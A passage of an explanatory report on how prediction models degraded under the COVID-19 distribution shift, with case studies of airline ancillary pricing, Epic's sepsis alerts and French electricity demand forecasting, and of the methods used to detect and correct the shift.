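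The scan is best at finding bookings that used to be rare. If solo one-way trips were already the most common kind, they never get low p-values, no matter how much their number grows. The method also needs categorical inputs, so Garg and colleagues split each numeric input at its quartiles. The four resulting bins are equally common and none is rare, so in the original version of the method a numeric input gives a signal only through unusual combinations with other inputs.

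### Causal forests as a test for concept drift

For changes in P(y|x), Garg and colleagues used causal forests, which economists use to estimate how a treatment's effect varies from person to person. They cite the general version in *Generalized Random Forests* (Athey, Tibshirani and Wager, 2016). *Estimation and Inference of Heterogeneous Treatment Effects using Random Forests* (Wager and Athey, 2015) gives the simpler form.

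The "treatment" here is the pandemic. Every booking before March 2020 counts as untreated and every later one as treated. The forest estimates

τ(x) = P(purchase | x, during the pandemic) − P(purchase | x, before it)

If τ(x) is zero for every x, there is no concept drift.

Each tree in the forest splits the bookings by their inputs into small groups called leaves. One leaf might hold solo customers who booked a short one-way flight less than three days ahead. Within each leaf, the tree subtracts the purchase rate before March 2020 from the rate afterwards. Each tree is grown on a random part of the data, and the forest averages the trees' estimates for a given x. In the version that Wager and Athey analyse, one part of the data decides where a tree splits and another part supplies the purchase rates. Otherwise, the splits would favour leaves where the difference was large by chance, and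 that difference would be mistaken for an effect.

The forest also gives a margin of error, so Garg and colleagues could sort customers into those more likely to buy than before, those less likely, and those with no reliable change. The margin is wide when purchases are rare, as in Shukla and colleagues' data, which had about 6 purchases for every 100 non-purchases. Distinguishing a rise from 6% to 9% in a single leaf's purchase rate from chance takes roughly 600 bookings from each period at the usual 5% significance level.

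### The simulated test

Garg and colleagues first tried both methods on simulated data, in which customers chose seats on ten long-distance flights. They created the shift by changing the rate at which customers arrived, and gave the methods the time of booking and the number of seats already sold as inputs.

The subset scan flagged 26.01% of the new records as shifted. Lead times in the new data peaked near 4,000 on the simulator's scale, but the scan flagged bookings above 5,000. The old data already contained a few bookings in the lower range, so the scan treated bookings there as normal. The causal forest classed 23.26% of customers as more likely to buy than before and 0.56% as less likely. Garg and colleagues conclude that the causal forest did better.

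That conclusion is doubtful. The simulation changed customers' arrival times, and nothing in its description suggests that it also changed how customers chose. If so, it contained only covariate shift, and a test for concept drift should have flagged almost nobody. The 23.26% would then be false alarms, or a sign that the two inputs left out something that affects purchases, such as which seats remained or at what price. The percentages also show only how many customers each method flagged, not how many it flagged correctly, although a simulation can record exactly whose purchase probability changed.

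### What the September 2020 result supports

Garg and colleagues trained the subset scan on the airline's real bookings from March 2019 to February 2020. The causal forest also needed examples from the pandemic, so they added bookings from March to August 2020 to its training data. They then applied both methods to bookings from September 2020. Both indicated shifts in all five inputs. Garg and colleagues show these shifts in density plots but don't report how many customers had changed or by how much.

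The causal interpretation, that COVID-19 changed customers' behaviour, requires two assumptions that Wager and Athey state. One is unconfoundedness, which means that among customers with the same inputs, treatment must be as good as random. Here, treatment depended entirely on the date, so any other difference between the periods counts as an effect of the pandemic, and there was no group of customers unaffected by the pandemic in the same months to compare against.

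One such difference is the season, since the untreated bookings cover a full year and the treated ones in training run from March to August. Shukla and colleagues report that demand for extras varies strongly with the season, but the month is not one of the five inputs. Comparing the same months of 2019 and 2020, as Ji and colleagues did with insurance claims, would have removed much of this problem.

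Price is also missing from the five inputs, although it affects every purchase and the airline's own models helped to set it. If the system offered deeper discounts in summer 2020, the forest would show customers as keener to buy. Adding the price can be difficult. *Willingness-to-pay estimation for airline ancillary seats under censored price exposure* (2026), on seat pricing, starts from the problem that transaction logs do not show the price an airline offered to customers who bought nothing.

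These objections cast more doubt on what caused the change than on whether there was one. A pricing model goes wrong when customers with the same input data start buying at a different rate, whether the reason is a virus, a discount or the time of year.

Wager and Athey's other assumption, overlap, matters for both claims. It requires each kind of customer to appear in both periods. If families stopped booking long-haul return trips in 2020, no method can learn from the data how they would have behaved, and the forest can only extrapolate from similar customers.

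The hardest problem is deciding which customers count as the same kind. Suppose that among solo one-way travellers, people on short errands buy a checked bag 5% of the time and people moving home buy one 30% of the time. If one in ten was moving home in 2019, 7.5% of the whole group bought a bag. If half were moving home in 2020, the figure rose to 17.5%, even though neither kind of traveller had changed its habits. An airline that recorded the purpose of each trip would see covariate shift, while one that did not would see concept drift. The forest's result could therefore change if a sixth input were added to its five.

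### Linking the shift to the lost accuracy

Neither method shows which shift brought the AUC down. If every customer had become twice as likely to buy, the causal forest would have shown strong concept drift even though the model still ranked customers as well as before.

Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, start from the model's errors instead. Let R_old(x) and R_new(x) be its average error on customers with inputs x in each period. They define a shared mix of customers, weighted towards those who are common in both periods, and split the rise in average error into three parts:

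- the change in R_old when the old mix gives way to the shared one, which is large if customers who were always hard to predict have become more common
- the difference between R_new and R_old on the shared mix, which measures concept drift
- the change in R_new when the shared mix gives way to the new one, which is large if the model does badly on customers it rarely or never saw in training

To address the first part, an airline could reweight its old bookings. For concept drift it would need newly labelled bookings or better inputs, and for unfamiliar customers it would need data about them in particular. The split requires an error that is averaged over individual customers. The AUC compares pairs of customers, so the airline would have to replace it with something like the squared error of the probabilities.

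An average can also hide a group that does much worse than the rest. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2025) presents tests for whether any sufficiently large subgroup has lost more accuracy than the analyst will tolerate, separately for covariate shift and for concept drift. If one has, a further test checks whether a change in a few inputs is enough to explain the loss. These tests need less data than estimating the size of every change, so they would have suited an airline with few bookings. They still depend on the recorded inputs and on labels from after the shock.

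### Detection after six months

Garg and colleagues propose using their two methods one after the other. The subset scan would monitor incoming bookings, since it needs no labels or examples of the new conditions. If the share of odd bookings stayed above a limit for long enough, the airline would begin training a causal forest on them. It could then reweight the shifted records, fit a separate model to each pattern or fall back on rules written by its staff, though Garg and colleagues had not yet tested these repairs.

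The weak point is the time needed to collect enough labels. Each label arrives almost at once, because the customer buys or declines during the booking, but the causal forest in the study used six months of them. With six months of new labelled bookings, the airline could also have retrained the pricing model. Few people were booking flights in spring 2020, and a smaller dataset might not have been enough for either purpose. In Shukla and colleagues' tests, a neural network reached an AUC of 0.68 on a dataset of 41,000 booking sessions and 0.77 on one of 72,000.

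In *Dynamic pricing of airline ancillaries under distribution shift*, Garg (2022) later used the causal forest's estimates to correct the purchase probabilities and to tune a network that sets prices directly. Both methods improved pricing in simulations based on real customer data, but Garg did not test them on live customers. Historical records cannot fully show how customers would respond to a new price.

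## Hospitals: sepsis alerts in the first wave

In April 2020 the University of Michigan's hospital paused its automatic sepsis alerts because nurses said there were too many. Researchers later counted the alerts at 24 hospitals and confirmed a steep rise, but they did not measure how many alerts were correct. A hospital may need days to establish whether a patient had sepsis, while the airline knew at once whether a customer had bought a bag. Even then, doctors can disagree about the diagnosis.

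### The model and its threshold

Sepsis is a severe inflammatory response to an infection, in which organs begin to fail. One in three patients who die in hospital has it, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Early treatment saves lives, but early signs such as fever also occur in many other illnesses.

Epic Systems, which sells patient-record software to hospitals, released the first version of its Epic Sepsis Model in 2018. The model is a penalised logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs, such as laboratory results and medication, and converts the sum into a probability. Every 15 minutes it gives each patient a score from 0 to 100. Karandeep Singh, who headed the University of Michigan's committee for clinical AI, explains in the university's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike* that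 the score is meant to be the percentage chance of sepsis within six hours. Michigan's system sent an alert at a score of 6, and many other hospitals used 5 or 6. Even if the scores were perfectly accurate, alerts for patients scoring exactly 6 would include about 16 false alarms for every correct one.

Epic's sepsis model was already weak before the pandemic. Wong, Otles and colleagues tested it in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021), using 38,455 hospitalisations at Michigan from December 2018 to October 2019. The AUC was 0.63, whereas Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. The model flagged 18% of hospitalisations and still missed 67% of the patients with sepsis. About 12% of flagged patients had sepsis, compared with 7% of all patients.

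### More alerts for fewer patients

Michigan paused the alerts three to four weeks after its first COVID-19 patient arrived. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) checked the nurses' impression in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*. They collected the model's scores from four health systems for November 2019 to April 2020. They applied a threshold of 6 at every hospital, counted at most one alert per patient per day, and aligned the hospitals by the week of their first COVID-19 case.

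| Week | Patients in hospital | Alerts per day | Share of patients with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 weeks before first case | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
| Week of first case | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
| 1 week after | 8,593 | 911 | 11% |
| 2 weeks after | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| 3 weeks after | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| 4 weeks after | 6,475 | 1,478 | 23% |
| 5 weeks after | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23% |

The study mainly compares two single weeks, one three weeks before the first case and one three weeks after it. Daily alerts rose by 43%, from 953 to 1,363, although the number of patients fell by 35%, from 10,159 to 6,634. The share of patients with an alert rose from 9% to 21%. Two weeks later there were 1,504 alerts a day, 58% more than before the pandemic.

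Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, which removed many fairly healthy people from the wards. If none of these missing patients would have triggered an alert, the same 953 alerts among 6,634 patients would have raised the share of patients with alerts to 14%. Cancellations can therefore explain at most 5 points of the 11-point rise, since some of the missing patients would have triggered alerts too. The other 6 points, or 410 additional alerts a day, must have come from new kinds of patients or from patients who were sicker than usual.

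The weekly figures show the two effects one after the other. In the first week after the first case, the hospitals had 1,237 fewer patients than the week before but almost the same number of alerts, as one would expect if the people staying away were mostly healthy. Between the second and third weeks, the number of patients fell by only 227 while daily alerts rose by 321. A fall in patient numbers cannot by itself add alerts, so by then the hospitals must have been taking in people who scored higher. The share of patients with alerts rose at most of the larger hospitals but varied more at the smaller ones.

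### Sicker patients or a changed meaning of fever

In *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, a letter to the *New England Journal of Medicine*, Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021) describe the Michigan alerts as spurious. They attribute the alerts to changes in the patients' demographic characteristics, and write that the shift "fundamentally altered the relationship between fevers and bacterial sepsis". Before 2020, a fever in a hospital patient was a fair sign of a bacterial infection, but in April 2020 it was often a sign of COVID-19. If the relationship did change in this way, the same inputs now meant a lower probability of bacterial sepsis, which is concept drift.

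Wong, Cao and colleagues are more cautious. They think cancelled operations and sicker patients can explain the higher share of patients with alerts. That would make the change covariate shift. More than a quarter of the patients hospitalised with COVID-19 in the first wave needed intensive care or died, so high scores were to be expected. Singh co-wrote both papers and gives both explanations in the university's account of the second.

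The first version of the model has fixed coefficients, so whether it sends an alert depends only on a patient's inputs. A rise in alerts therefore proves that P(x) changed. It does not show whether P(y|x) changed, because the count would have been the same whether the additional alerts were all right or all wrong.

Both explanations may also be partly true, and as with the airline's solo travellers, the difference between them depends on which inputs are recorded. In a made-up example, 20 of every 100 patients with a fever had bacterial sepsis in 2019. In April 2020, a hospital has 100 such patients plus another 100 with a fever from COVID-19, 5 of whom also have bacterial sepsis. The risk of bacterial sepsis among all patients with a fever falls from 20% to 12.5%. A model with COVID-19 status as an input would treat these as two groups, each with a stable risk. Hospitals could not have recorded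 that input before the disease existed, whereas the airline could have asked about the purpose of a trip in 2019.

To settle the matter, a hospital would need diagnoses for patients from both periods. Clinicians could review a sample of records without seeing the scores and decide whether each patient had bacterial sepsis, sepsis caused by COVID-19, or neither. The hospital should then compare patients with similar scores across the two periods. The share with bacterial sepsis at a given score would be the same as before if patients were simply sicker, but lower if fever had become a weaker sign of bacterial sepsis. The sample should also include patients without alerts so that the hospital can identify missed cases.

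About 350 alerts from each period would give an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the share of correct alerts from 12% to 6%, at the usual 5% significance level. The 24 hospitals produced more than that in a day. Even a clear fall would not prove that fever was responsible, since many combinations of inputs lead to the same score.

The pause was defensible under either explanation. Wong, Cao and colleagues point out that even accurate alerts can be disruptive when staff are short of time. They also note that many hospitals designed their response to a sepsis alert for bacterial infections, so it may not suit a patient with COVID-19.

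### Disputed labels

The reviewers would first have to agree on what counts as sepsis. Epic fitted the first version to billing codes and set the onset at the moment a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. Singh objects that billing practices differ between hospitals and that clinicians miss cases. A model fitted to such labels predicts which cases clinicians will recognise.

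Researchers now mostly compute labels from the patient record, but they use several definitions of sepsis. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, applied three of them to the same scores for 198,494 hospital visits in Massachusetts. The scores came from the second version of Epic's model, released in 2022.

| Definition | Main use | Visits with sepsis | AUC |
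|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | Research | 2.9% | 0.89 |
| SEP-1 | Hospital quality reports | 1.2% | 0.94 |
| Adult Sepsis Event | Public health surveillance | 2.0% | 0.85 |

If a hospital changed its definition of sepsis from Sepsis-3 to Adult Sepsis Event, the AUC would fall from 0.89 to 0.85 even with the same patients and model. The hospital could easily mistake this for drift. A higher AUC also doesn't mean that a larger share of alerts is correct. SEP-1 has the highest AUC because its cases are easy to rank, but they are rare. At a threshold of 9, at most about 6% of flagged visits could have met SEP-1, while 11.4% met Sepsis-3.

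All these labels arrive late. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) counted a patient under Sepsis-3 only if the patient had a body-fluid culture, at least two doses of antibiotics and signs of organ dysfunction. Those signs may appear up to a day after the suspected infection. This definition excludes patients whom nobody treated for sepsis. In April 2020, such a label would also have depended on how often doctors gave antibiotics to COVID-19 patients as a precaution.

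### When an alert changes the outcome

An effective alert can also look inaccurate in the data. If treatment prompted by an alert prevents the predicted illness, the record will show a false alarm. Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, simulated this effect for medical prediction models in general. When alerts increased the share of patients treated by 16 percentage points, the observed share of correct alerts was about 65% off its true value, although the model had not become worse. A hospital that relied on the observed figure might switch off a useful model.

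Their correction estimates how many alerts would have been correct if nobody had acted on them:

share of correct alerts = P(D|A) − CE / P(A)

Here P(D|A) is the observed share of patients with an alert who become ill, P(A) is the share of all patients who have an alert, and CE is how much using the model changes the rate of illness among all patients. Suppose 20% of patients have an alert, 12% of those become ill, and the alerts prevent illness in 1% of all patients. CE is then −0.01, and the corrected share is 0.12 + 0.01/0.20, or 17%.

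The formula requires a good estimate of how well the treatment works, and it assumes that the model affects care only through its alerts. So far it covers only models that make one prediction per patient, which excludes a sepsis model that rescores every patient every 15 minutes.

With sepsis, the bias can also go in the opposite direction. An alert may prompt a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, and because those orders are part of the definition of sepsis, the alert can help create the label that makes it count as correct. Wong, Currey and colleagues checked for this and found no significant rise in recorded sepsis after hospitals adopted the new version, but those hospitals had already been using the old version's alerts.

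### Version 2 and two ways of scoring it

The second version of the model is an ensemble of decision trees that hospitals can tune on their own records. Wong, Currey and colleagues tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four American health systems between August 2023 and March 2025. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 at Michigan to 0.92 at MetroHealth in Cleveland. The first version, running in the background on the same patients, had an AUC of between 0.65 and 0.84.

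To compare the systems, they set each one's threshold so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases. At those thresholds, between 13% and 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. The threshold was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta, so Michigan would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases if it had copied Emory's. A single threshold such as 6 was unlikely to suit hundreds of hospitals, even without a pandemic. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) reports results for the first version at two Houston emergency departments in 2023. With a threshold of 6, the model sent alerts for only 5% of visits, and its median warning time was zero minutes.

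The improvement in version 2 looks smaller when researchers evaluate the model per prediction instead of per patient. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, applied both methods to 31,951 hospitalisations at three hospitals near Boston, with an alert threshold of 25.

- In patient-level scoring, each hospitalisation counts once. For a patient with sepsis, the researchers take the highest score from the eight hours before onset. For anyone else, they take the highest score from the whole stay.
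- In prediction-level scoring, the researchers look at every patient every hour. They take the highest score of the past two hours and check whether sepsis begins in the next eight.

The AUC was 0.86 by the first method, with 6 false alerts for each correct one, and 0.62 by the second, with 24. When Tuttle and colleagues muted further alerts for eight hours after each one, as hospitals often do, the prediction-level AUC fell to 0.53. Muting alerts after an early false alarm can block a useful one later.

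Patient-level scoring overstates performance because it uses later outcomes that are unknown at the time of an alert. If a patient's score spikes on the second day and sepsis begins on the ninth, the false alarm on the second day isn't counted. Patients without sepsis also had a median stay of 4.7 hours, compared with 6.8 days for those with it, which left little time for a false alarm. Nurses receive alerts one at a time, so the prediction-level figures are closer to their experience.

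The AUC of 0.62 is probably lower than the model generally achieves. Tuttle and colleagues used the version without local tuning, whereas Dutta and colleagues used a locally trained version and got a prediction-level AUC of 0.84 over the same eight hours. Tuttle and colleagues also calculated the AUC separately for each hour after admission and averaged the results, so predicting higher risk soon after arrival, when sepsis is most common, did not raise the model's score.

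The choice of metric matters for detecting drift. When hospitals cancelled routine care in 2020, they admitted far fewer short-stay patients. That alone could have lowered a patient-level AUC, because the remaining patients without sepsis stayed longer on average and had more time to trigger a false alarm.

### Silent trial runs

Hospitals can avoid some of these problems by running a model silently, so that it scores real patients but clinicians do not see the results. The alerts then cannot influence treatment or labels. Finlayson and colleagues recommend this whenever a hospital introduces a model in a new setting. Dutta and colleagues ran version 2 silently for more than five months before deciding whether to use it, and found no decline in its performance. Tuttle and colleagues' scores also came from a silent run.

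Running a model silently is harder once staff rely on it. Wong, Currey and colleagues would have liked to run both versions silently side by side, but the hospitals needed one of them for patient care. The new version therefore sent the alerts while the old one ran in the background.

A silent run in autumn 2019, like a test split by date, would have included nobody with COVID-19. Silent running is more useful after a shock. A hospital that has paused its alerts can keep the model running in the background, compare its scores with diagnoses as they arrive, and turn the alerts back on when the results justify it.

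### Reporting problems and switching a model off

Finlayson and colleagues sort the causes of dataset shift in hospitals into three classes and give published examples of each in their *Supplement to "The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence"*.

**Technology** covers new scanners, laboratory tests, record systems and coding schemes. When American hospitals and insurers switched to the next edition of the standard diagnosis codes, one in six diagnostic categories immediately changed in frequency by more than 20%.

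**Population and setting** covers new patient groups, new treatments, new diseases and seasons. For example, a model that predicted rheumatoid arthritis outcomes had an AUC of 0.91 at the university hospital where researchers developed it and 0.74 at a public hospital.

**Behaviour** covers what patients, doctors and billing departments do. After Medicare introduced new sepsis codes and payment categories, recorded cases of severe sepsis rose 2.8-fold almost immediately. The timing of a laboratory test can also be more useful to a model than its result, because doctors order some tests only when they are worried. If a hospital starts ordering such a test for everyone, risk scores may rise even though patients are no sicker.

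Someone in the hospital knows about many of these changes in advance. The IT department schedules software updates, and the billing office hears about new codes. Finlayson and colleagues therefore want a committee of clinicians and technical staff to collect these notices and check the affected models. They usually recommend retraining, and sometimes suggest learning methods meant to withstand shift. Other researchers have tested such methods on surgical and intensive-care records. Hospitals get no advance notice of a new disease. In that case, Finlayson and colleagues advise monitoring the model's performance, keeping a channel open for clinicians' reports, and retraining the model or switching it off temporarily, depending on the cause.

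They add that reporting problems should be easy, and that the committee should tell anyone who reports one that it has noted the problem and what it has done. Michigan had such a committee, which acted within weeks, long before anyone could have assembled reliable labels.

This kind of monitoring is much better at detecting too many alerts than too few, because nurses notice an alarm that keeps going off but have no reason to report one that stays silent. It took a study of more than 38,000 hospitalisations to establish that the model missed two thirds of sepsis patients in 2019. If COVID-19 had lowered the scores of patients with bacterial sepsis, the nurses might have reported nothing.

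Switching the alerts off also meant losing whatever help they gave. In the 2018–2019 study, the model identified 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time, or about four a week, while flagging roughly 150 hospitalisations a week. Michigan could instead have raised the threshold, as Instacart did for scarce groceries, which would have immediately reduced the number of alerts. But without current labels, Michigan could not have known which patients a higher threshold would miss, whereas Instacart could see within days which items its shoppers had found.

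### Legal duties to monitor

*From Algorithm to Bedside* (2026) reports that most clinical AI tools in use are never systematically re-evaluated and that regulators rarely require re-evaluation. *Development and Validation of Echocardiography Artificial Intelligence Models* cites a finding that only about 9% of the healthcare AI models approved by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) came with plans to monitor them after release.

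American rules for patient-record software are about to loosen. An earlier federal rule required developers of certified software to show users how a predictive tool works, its known risks, and how the developer maintains and updates it, Healthcare Dive reported. The government's health IT office published a new rule, HTI-5, on October 28, 2026. From December 28, the new rule removes these disclosure requirements and the duty to manage a predictive tool's risks, according to the National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification*. Developers will also no longer have to submit plans for testing their software in real use. Legal 500's *ONC's HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026) advises hospitals to review their contracts, since many of the removed safeguards will now depend on what they negotiate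 with suppliers.

Stricter duties apply if the FDA treats a sepsis alert as a medical device. The agency revised its guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software*, in January 2026. CITI Program, a provider of research training, lists time-critical alarms such as sepsis alerts among the functions that remain devices under the revised guidance. Their status is less clear in another National Law Review article, which notes that the FDA deleted most of the wording that automatically made time-critical software a device, but left it in at least one place. Software that is not a device is exempt from the FDA's requirements both before and after release, as the law firm Haynes Boone explains in *A New Era for Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026).

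The European Union's Medical Device Regulation more explicitly requires manufacturers to collect and analyse data on a device's performance throughout its lifetime, and software that informs diagnosis or treatment generally counts as a device. The EU's AI Act also requires developers of high-risk systems, and organisations that use them, to monitor those systems, but these duties do not yet apply to medical devices.

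## Electricity: forecasting French demand in the first lockdown

Électricité de France (EDF), the country's main electricity supplier, forecasts demand with a statistical model whose average error was about 1.4% before the pandemic. In the first month of the spring 2020 lockdown, the error rose to 4.8%. A power company learns actual demand almost at once, so it can correct its model every day. Obst, de Vilmarest and Goude (2020), in *Adaptive Methods for Short-Term Electricity Load Forecasting During COVID-19 Lockdown in France*, tested several ways of doing this at EDF.

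### The day-ahead forecast

Electricity supply has to match demand at every moment, and storage is limited. Producers and grid operators therefore use a forecast of demand, or load, to decide a day ahead which power stations to run. They start unneeded power stations if the forecast is too high, and have to find extra power at short notice if it is too low. *Forecasting time series with constraints* (Doumèche, Bach and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that cutting forecast errors by 1% saves a utility several hundred thousand dollars per gigawatt of peak demand.

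EDF's main forecasting tool is a generalised additive model, which adds up separate effects of the calendar, the temperature and recent demand. In simplified form:

load = day-of-week effect + a × (load one day earlier) + b × (load one week earlier) + f₁(date) + f₂(time of year) + f₃(temperature) + error

Each f is a smooth curve fitted to past records, with a penalty for sharp bends. The coefficient a has a different value for each day of the week. The full model also includes running averages of past temperatures. EDF fits 48 versions, one for each half-hour of the day, because the same temperature can affect demand differently at 4 am and at 7 pm.

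Obst and colleagues fitted the model to data from January 2012 to August 2019. They tested it on data from September 2019 to 15 March 2020, from the first month of lockdown, and from 16 April to 7 June. Their main measure is the mean absolute percentage error, the average gap between forecast and actual demand as a percentage of actual demand.

### Weekdays that resembled Saturdays

When offices and non-essential shops closed, electricity demand fell and its daily pattern on weekdays became similar to a Saturday's. The model's error rose from 1.39% before the lockdown to 4.83% in the first month of lockdown, and was still 3.12% in the later period. EDF's experts had to correct the forecasts by hand in the first weeks.

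Although the previous day's load was one of its inputs, the model could not fully adapt to lockdown by itself because its coefficients reflected the rhythm of a normal week. Demand usually rises on Monday as offices reopen, and the model added this rise to Sunday's load. In lockdown the rise was much smaller, so Monday's forecast was too high. When Obst and colleagues refitted the 8 pm model to lockdown data, the coefficient linking Monday's load to Sunday's fell sharply, while the one linking Saturday's load to Friday's rose.

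This was concept drift. A method that relies only on recent demand avoids some of these outdated relationships, but it loses information about the weather. The time-series model that Obst and colleagues tried had an error of 5.44% in the first month of lockdown, higher than the additive model's.

### Exponential forgetting

In one repair, Obst and colleagues kept the shape of each effect's curve and re-estimated only a multiplier for how strongly it counts. This left ten numbers to update instead of all the coefficients that define the curves, so a few days of data could make a difference.

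If f(x) is the list of effects for inputs x, and θ is the list of multipliers, the forecast is θ·f(x). Exponential forgetting chooses the θ that minimises

Σ e^(−μ(t−s)) × (y_s − θ·f(x_s))²

where the sum covers all days s before today, t, and y_s is the actual load on day s. Old errors count for less, but they never drop out completely, as they would if the engineers shortened the training window.

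The forgetting rate μ determines how fast the model adapts. If μ is 0.01 per day, a record loses half its weight in 69 days, and ten days after a break the new period has 10% of the total weight. If μ is 0.1 per day, the half-life is about 7 days, and the new period has 63% of the weight after ten days. But the faster rate makes the estimates noisier, as a shorter window did for Instacart.

Obst and colleagues chose μ by testing different values on the last year of the training data. That year contained no lockdown, so the best value suited ordinary drift. Exponential forgetting improved the forecasts before the pandemic, when the error was 1.26%, but the error still reached 3.94% in the first month of lockdown.

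### The Kalman filter

A Kalman filter also updates the multipliers after each observation, but it keeps track of how uncertain they are. It assumes that

- y_t = θ_t·f(x_t) + ε_t, where ε_t is random noise in demand with variance σ²
- θ_(t+1) = θ_t + η_t, where η_t is a random change in the multipliers with variance Q

The larger Q is, the faster the multipliers can change. The filter also needs P, the variance of its current estimate of θ. In the simplest case, with one multiplier and f(x) = 1, the update is:

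1. Calculate the gain, K = P / (P + σ²).
2. Add K × (actual load − forecast load) to the estimate.
3. Replace P with (1 − K) × P + Q.

Suppose the model forecasts 60 GW and the actual load is 52 GW on each of the first two days of lockdown. Let σ² be 1 and Q be 0. After years of stable data, P might be only 0.04, so the gain is 0.04/1.04, or about 0.04. The first day's error of 8 GW lowers the next forecast by only 0.3 GW.

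Suppose an engineer knows that a lockdown has begun and adds 4 to P before the first update. The gain becomes 4.04/5.04, or 0.80, and the next forecast falls by 6.4 GW.

| | No break | Break added |
|---|---|---|
| P before the first update | 0.04 | 4.04 |
| Gain on day 1 | 0.04 | 0.80 |
| Estimate after day 1 | 59.7 GW | 53.6 GW |
| Gain on day 2 | 0.04 | 0.44 |
| Estimate after day 2 | 59.4 GW | 52.9 GW |

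The gain falls again after the first day because the filter now has some data from the new period. If the drop had lasted only one day, the larger gain would have made the next forecast worse, at 53.6 GW against actual demand of 60 GW.

Obst and colleagues tested the filter with Q = 0, which treats the multipliers as constant, and with values of Q chosen to fit the training data. Each multiplier could have one of 31 variances, which gives about 800 trillion combinations for ten multipliers. They therefore started from zero and repeatedly changed the one variance that most improved the fit, which took fewer than 10,000 trials.

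They then repeated both tests with a break at the start of lockdown, when they raised the uncertainty to about its level at the start of training. The break cut the error in the first month from 4.81% to 2.79% with Q = 0, and from 3.66% to 2.73% with the fitted Q. Knowing when the change happened therefore helped more than carefully choosing the normal rate of drift.

### Fine-tuning on a few days

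Changing the multipliers cannot change the shape of a curve. Obst and colleagues therefore also tried fine-tuning, which starts from the old model and adjusts all its coefficients, β, using data from the lockdown. Each step is

β ← β − α × ∇L(β)

where L is the sum of squared errors on the lockdown data, ∇L is the direction in which that sum rises fastest, and α is a small step size. They took between 50 and 100 steps. A limited number of steps keeps the coefficients near their old values, so the model does not have to relearn the effect of winter temperatures from a few days in March.

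Fine-tuning had an error of 2.78% in the first month and 1.80% in the later period, compared with 2.73% and 1.62% for the Kalman filter with a fitted Q and a break. In this case, adjusting the whole model had no advantage over adjusting ten multipliers.

### Borrowing from Italy

All these methods need data from the new period, so they can do little on the first day. But Italy had locked down on 9 March, a week before the French test period began. Obst and colleagues built a similar model for Italy, fine-tuned it on data from 28 February onwards, and added the resulting changes to the French coefficients:

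new French β = old French β + ρ × (new Italian β − old Italian β)

Here ρ is the ratio of French to Italian electricity consumption. The researchers did not transfer changes to the time-of-year curve, because seasonal patterns differ between countries.

On 16 and 17 March, the Italian adjustment reduced the root mean squared error, which gives extra weight to large errors, from 3,005 MW to 1,984 MW. The Kalman filter with a break had an error of 2,674 MW because it had hardly any lockdown data yet. Even with the Italian adjustment, the error was almost twice the ordinary model's pre-lockdown average of 1,085 MW.

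The advantage did not last, because Italian demand recovered faster than French demand in the second month of lockdown and the adjustment carried that recovery over to the French forecasts. From 16 April to 7 June the percentage error was 6.09%, about twice that of the original model with no adjustment. Further fine-tuning on French data corrected this, but the results were then about the same as without the Italian data.

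A country's own first lockdown could be an equally poor guide to demand in a later one. When several European countries locked down again in autumn 2020, demand in France, Germany and the United Kingdom stayed close to normal for the season, according to Electricity Forum's *Power Demand Seen Holding Firm In Europe's Latest Lockdown*. Demand had dropped by 16% in the first week of the spring lockdown.

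### Combining forecasts, including a bad one

Obst and colleagues had 11 forecasting methods and no way of knowing in advance which would work best each week. They combined the forecasts in a weighted average,

ŷ_t = p₁ŷ₁ + p₂ŷ₂ + … + p_Nŷ_N

where ŷ₁ to ŷ_N are the individual forecasts and the weights p add up to 1. After each observation, an algorithm gave more weight to methods that would have improved the combined forecast.

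They also added a twelfth method, which used the ordinary additive model but treated every day as a Saturday. Its error in the first month was 6.09%, the highest of the twelve. Yet adding it lowered the error of the combination from 3.01% to 2.54%, the best result for that month. The other methods tended to forecast too much demand and the Saturday model too little, so their errors partly cancelled out. For example, if actual demand is 52 GW, forecasts of 55 and 49 GW average to the correct figure.

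| Average error | Before lockdown | First month | 16 April to 7 June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original additive model | 1.39% | 4.83% | 3.12% |
| Exponential forgetting | 1.26% | 3.94% | 1.97% |
| Kalman filter, fitted Q | 1.26% | 3.66% | 1.89% |
| Kalman filter, fitted Q and break | – | 2.73% | 1.62% |
| Fine-tuning | – | 2.78% | 1.80% |
| Italian adjustment | – | 4.11% | 6.09% |
| Every day a Saturday | 8.33% | 6.09% | 8.40% |
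| Combination without Saturday model | 1.28% | 3.01% | 1.44% |
| Combination with Saturday model | 1.28% | 2.54% | 1.49% |

The Saturday model offered protection against a disruption like the lockdown, but keeping it in the combination permanently would have made forecasts much less accurate in normal times. Its error before the lockdown was 8.33%, so giving it a fixed weight of 10% would have caused an average error of 0.8% even if all the other forecasts had been perfect, which is more than half of the combination's usual error.

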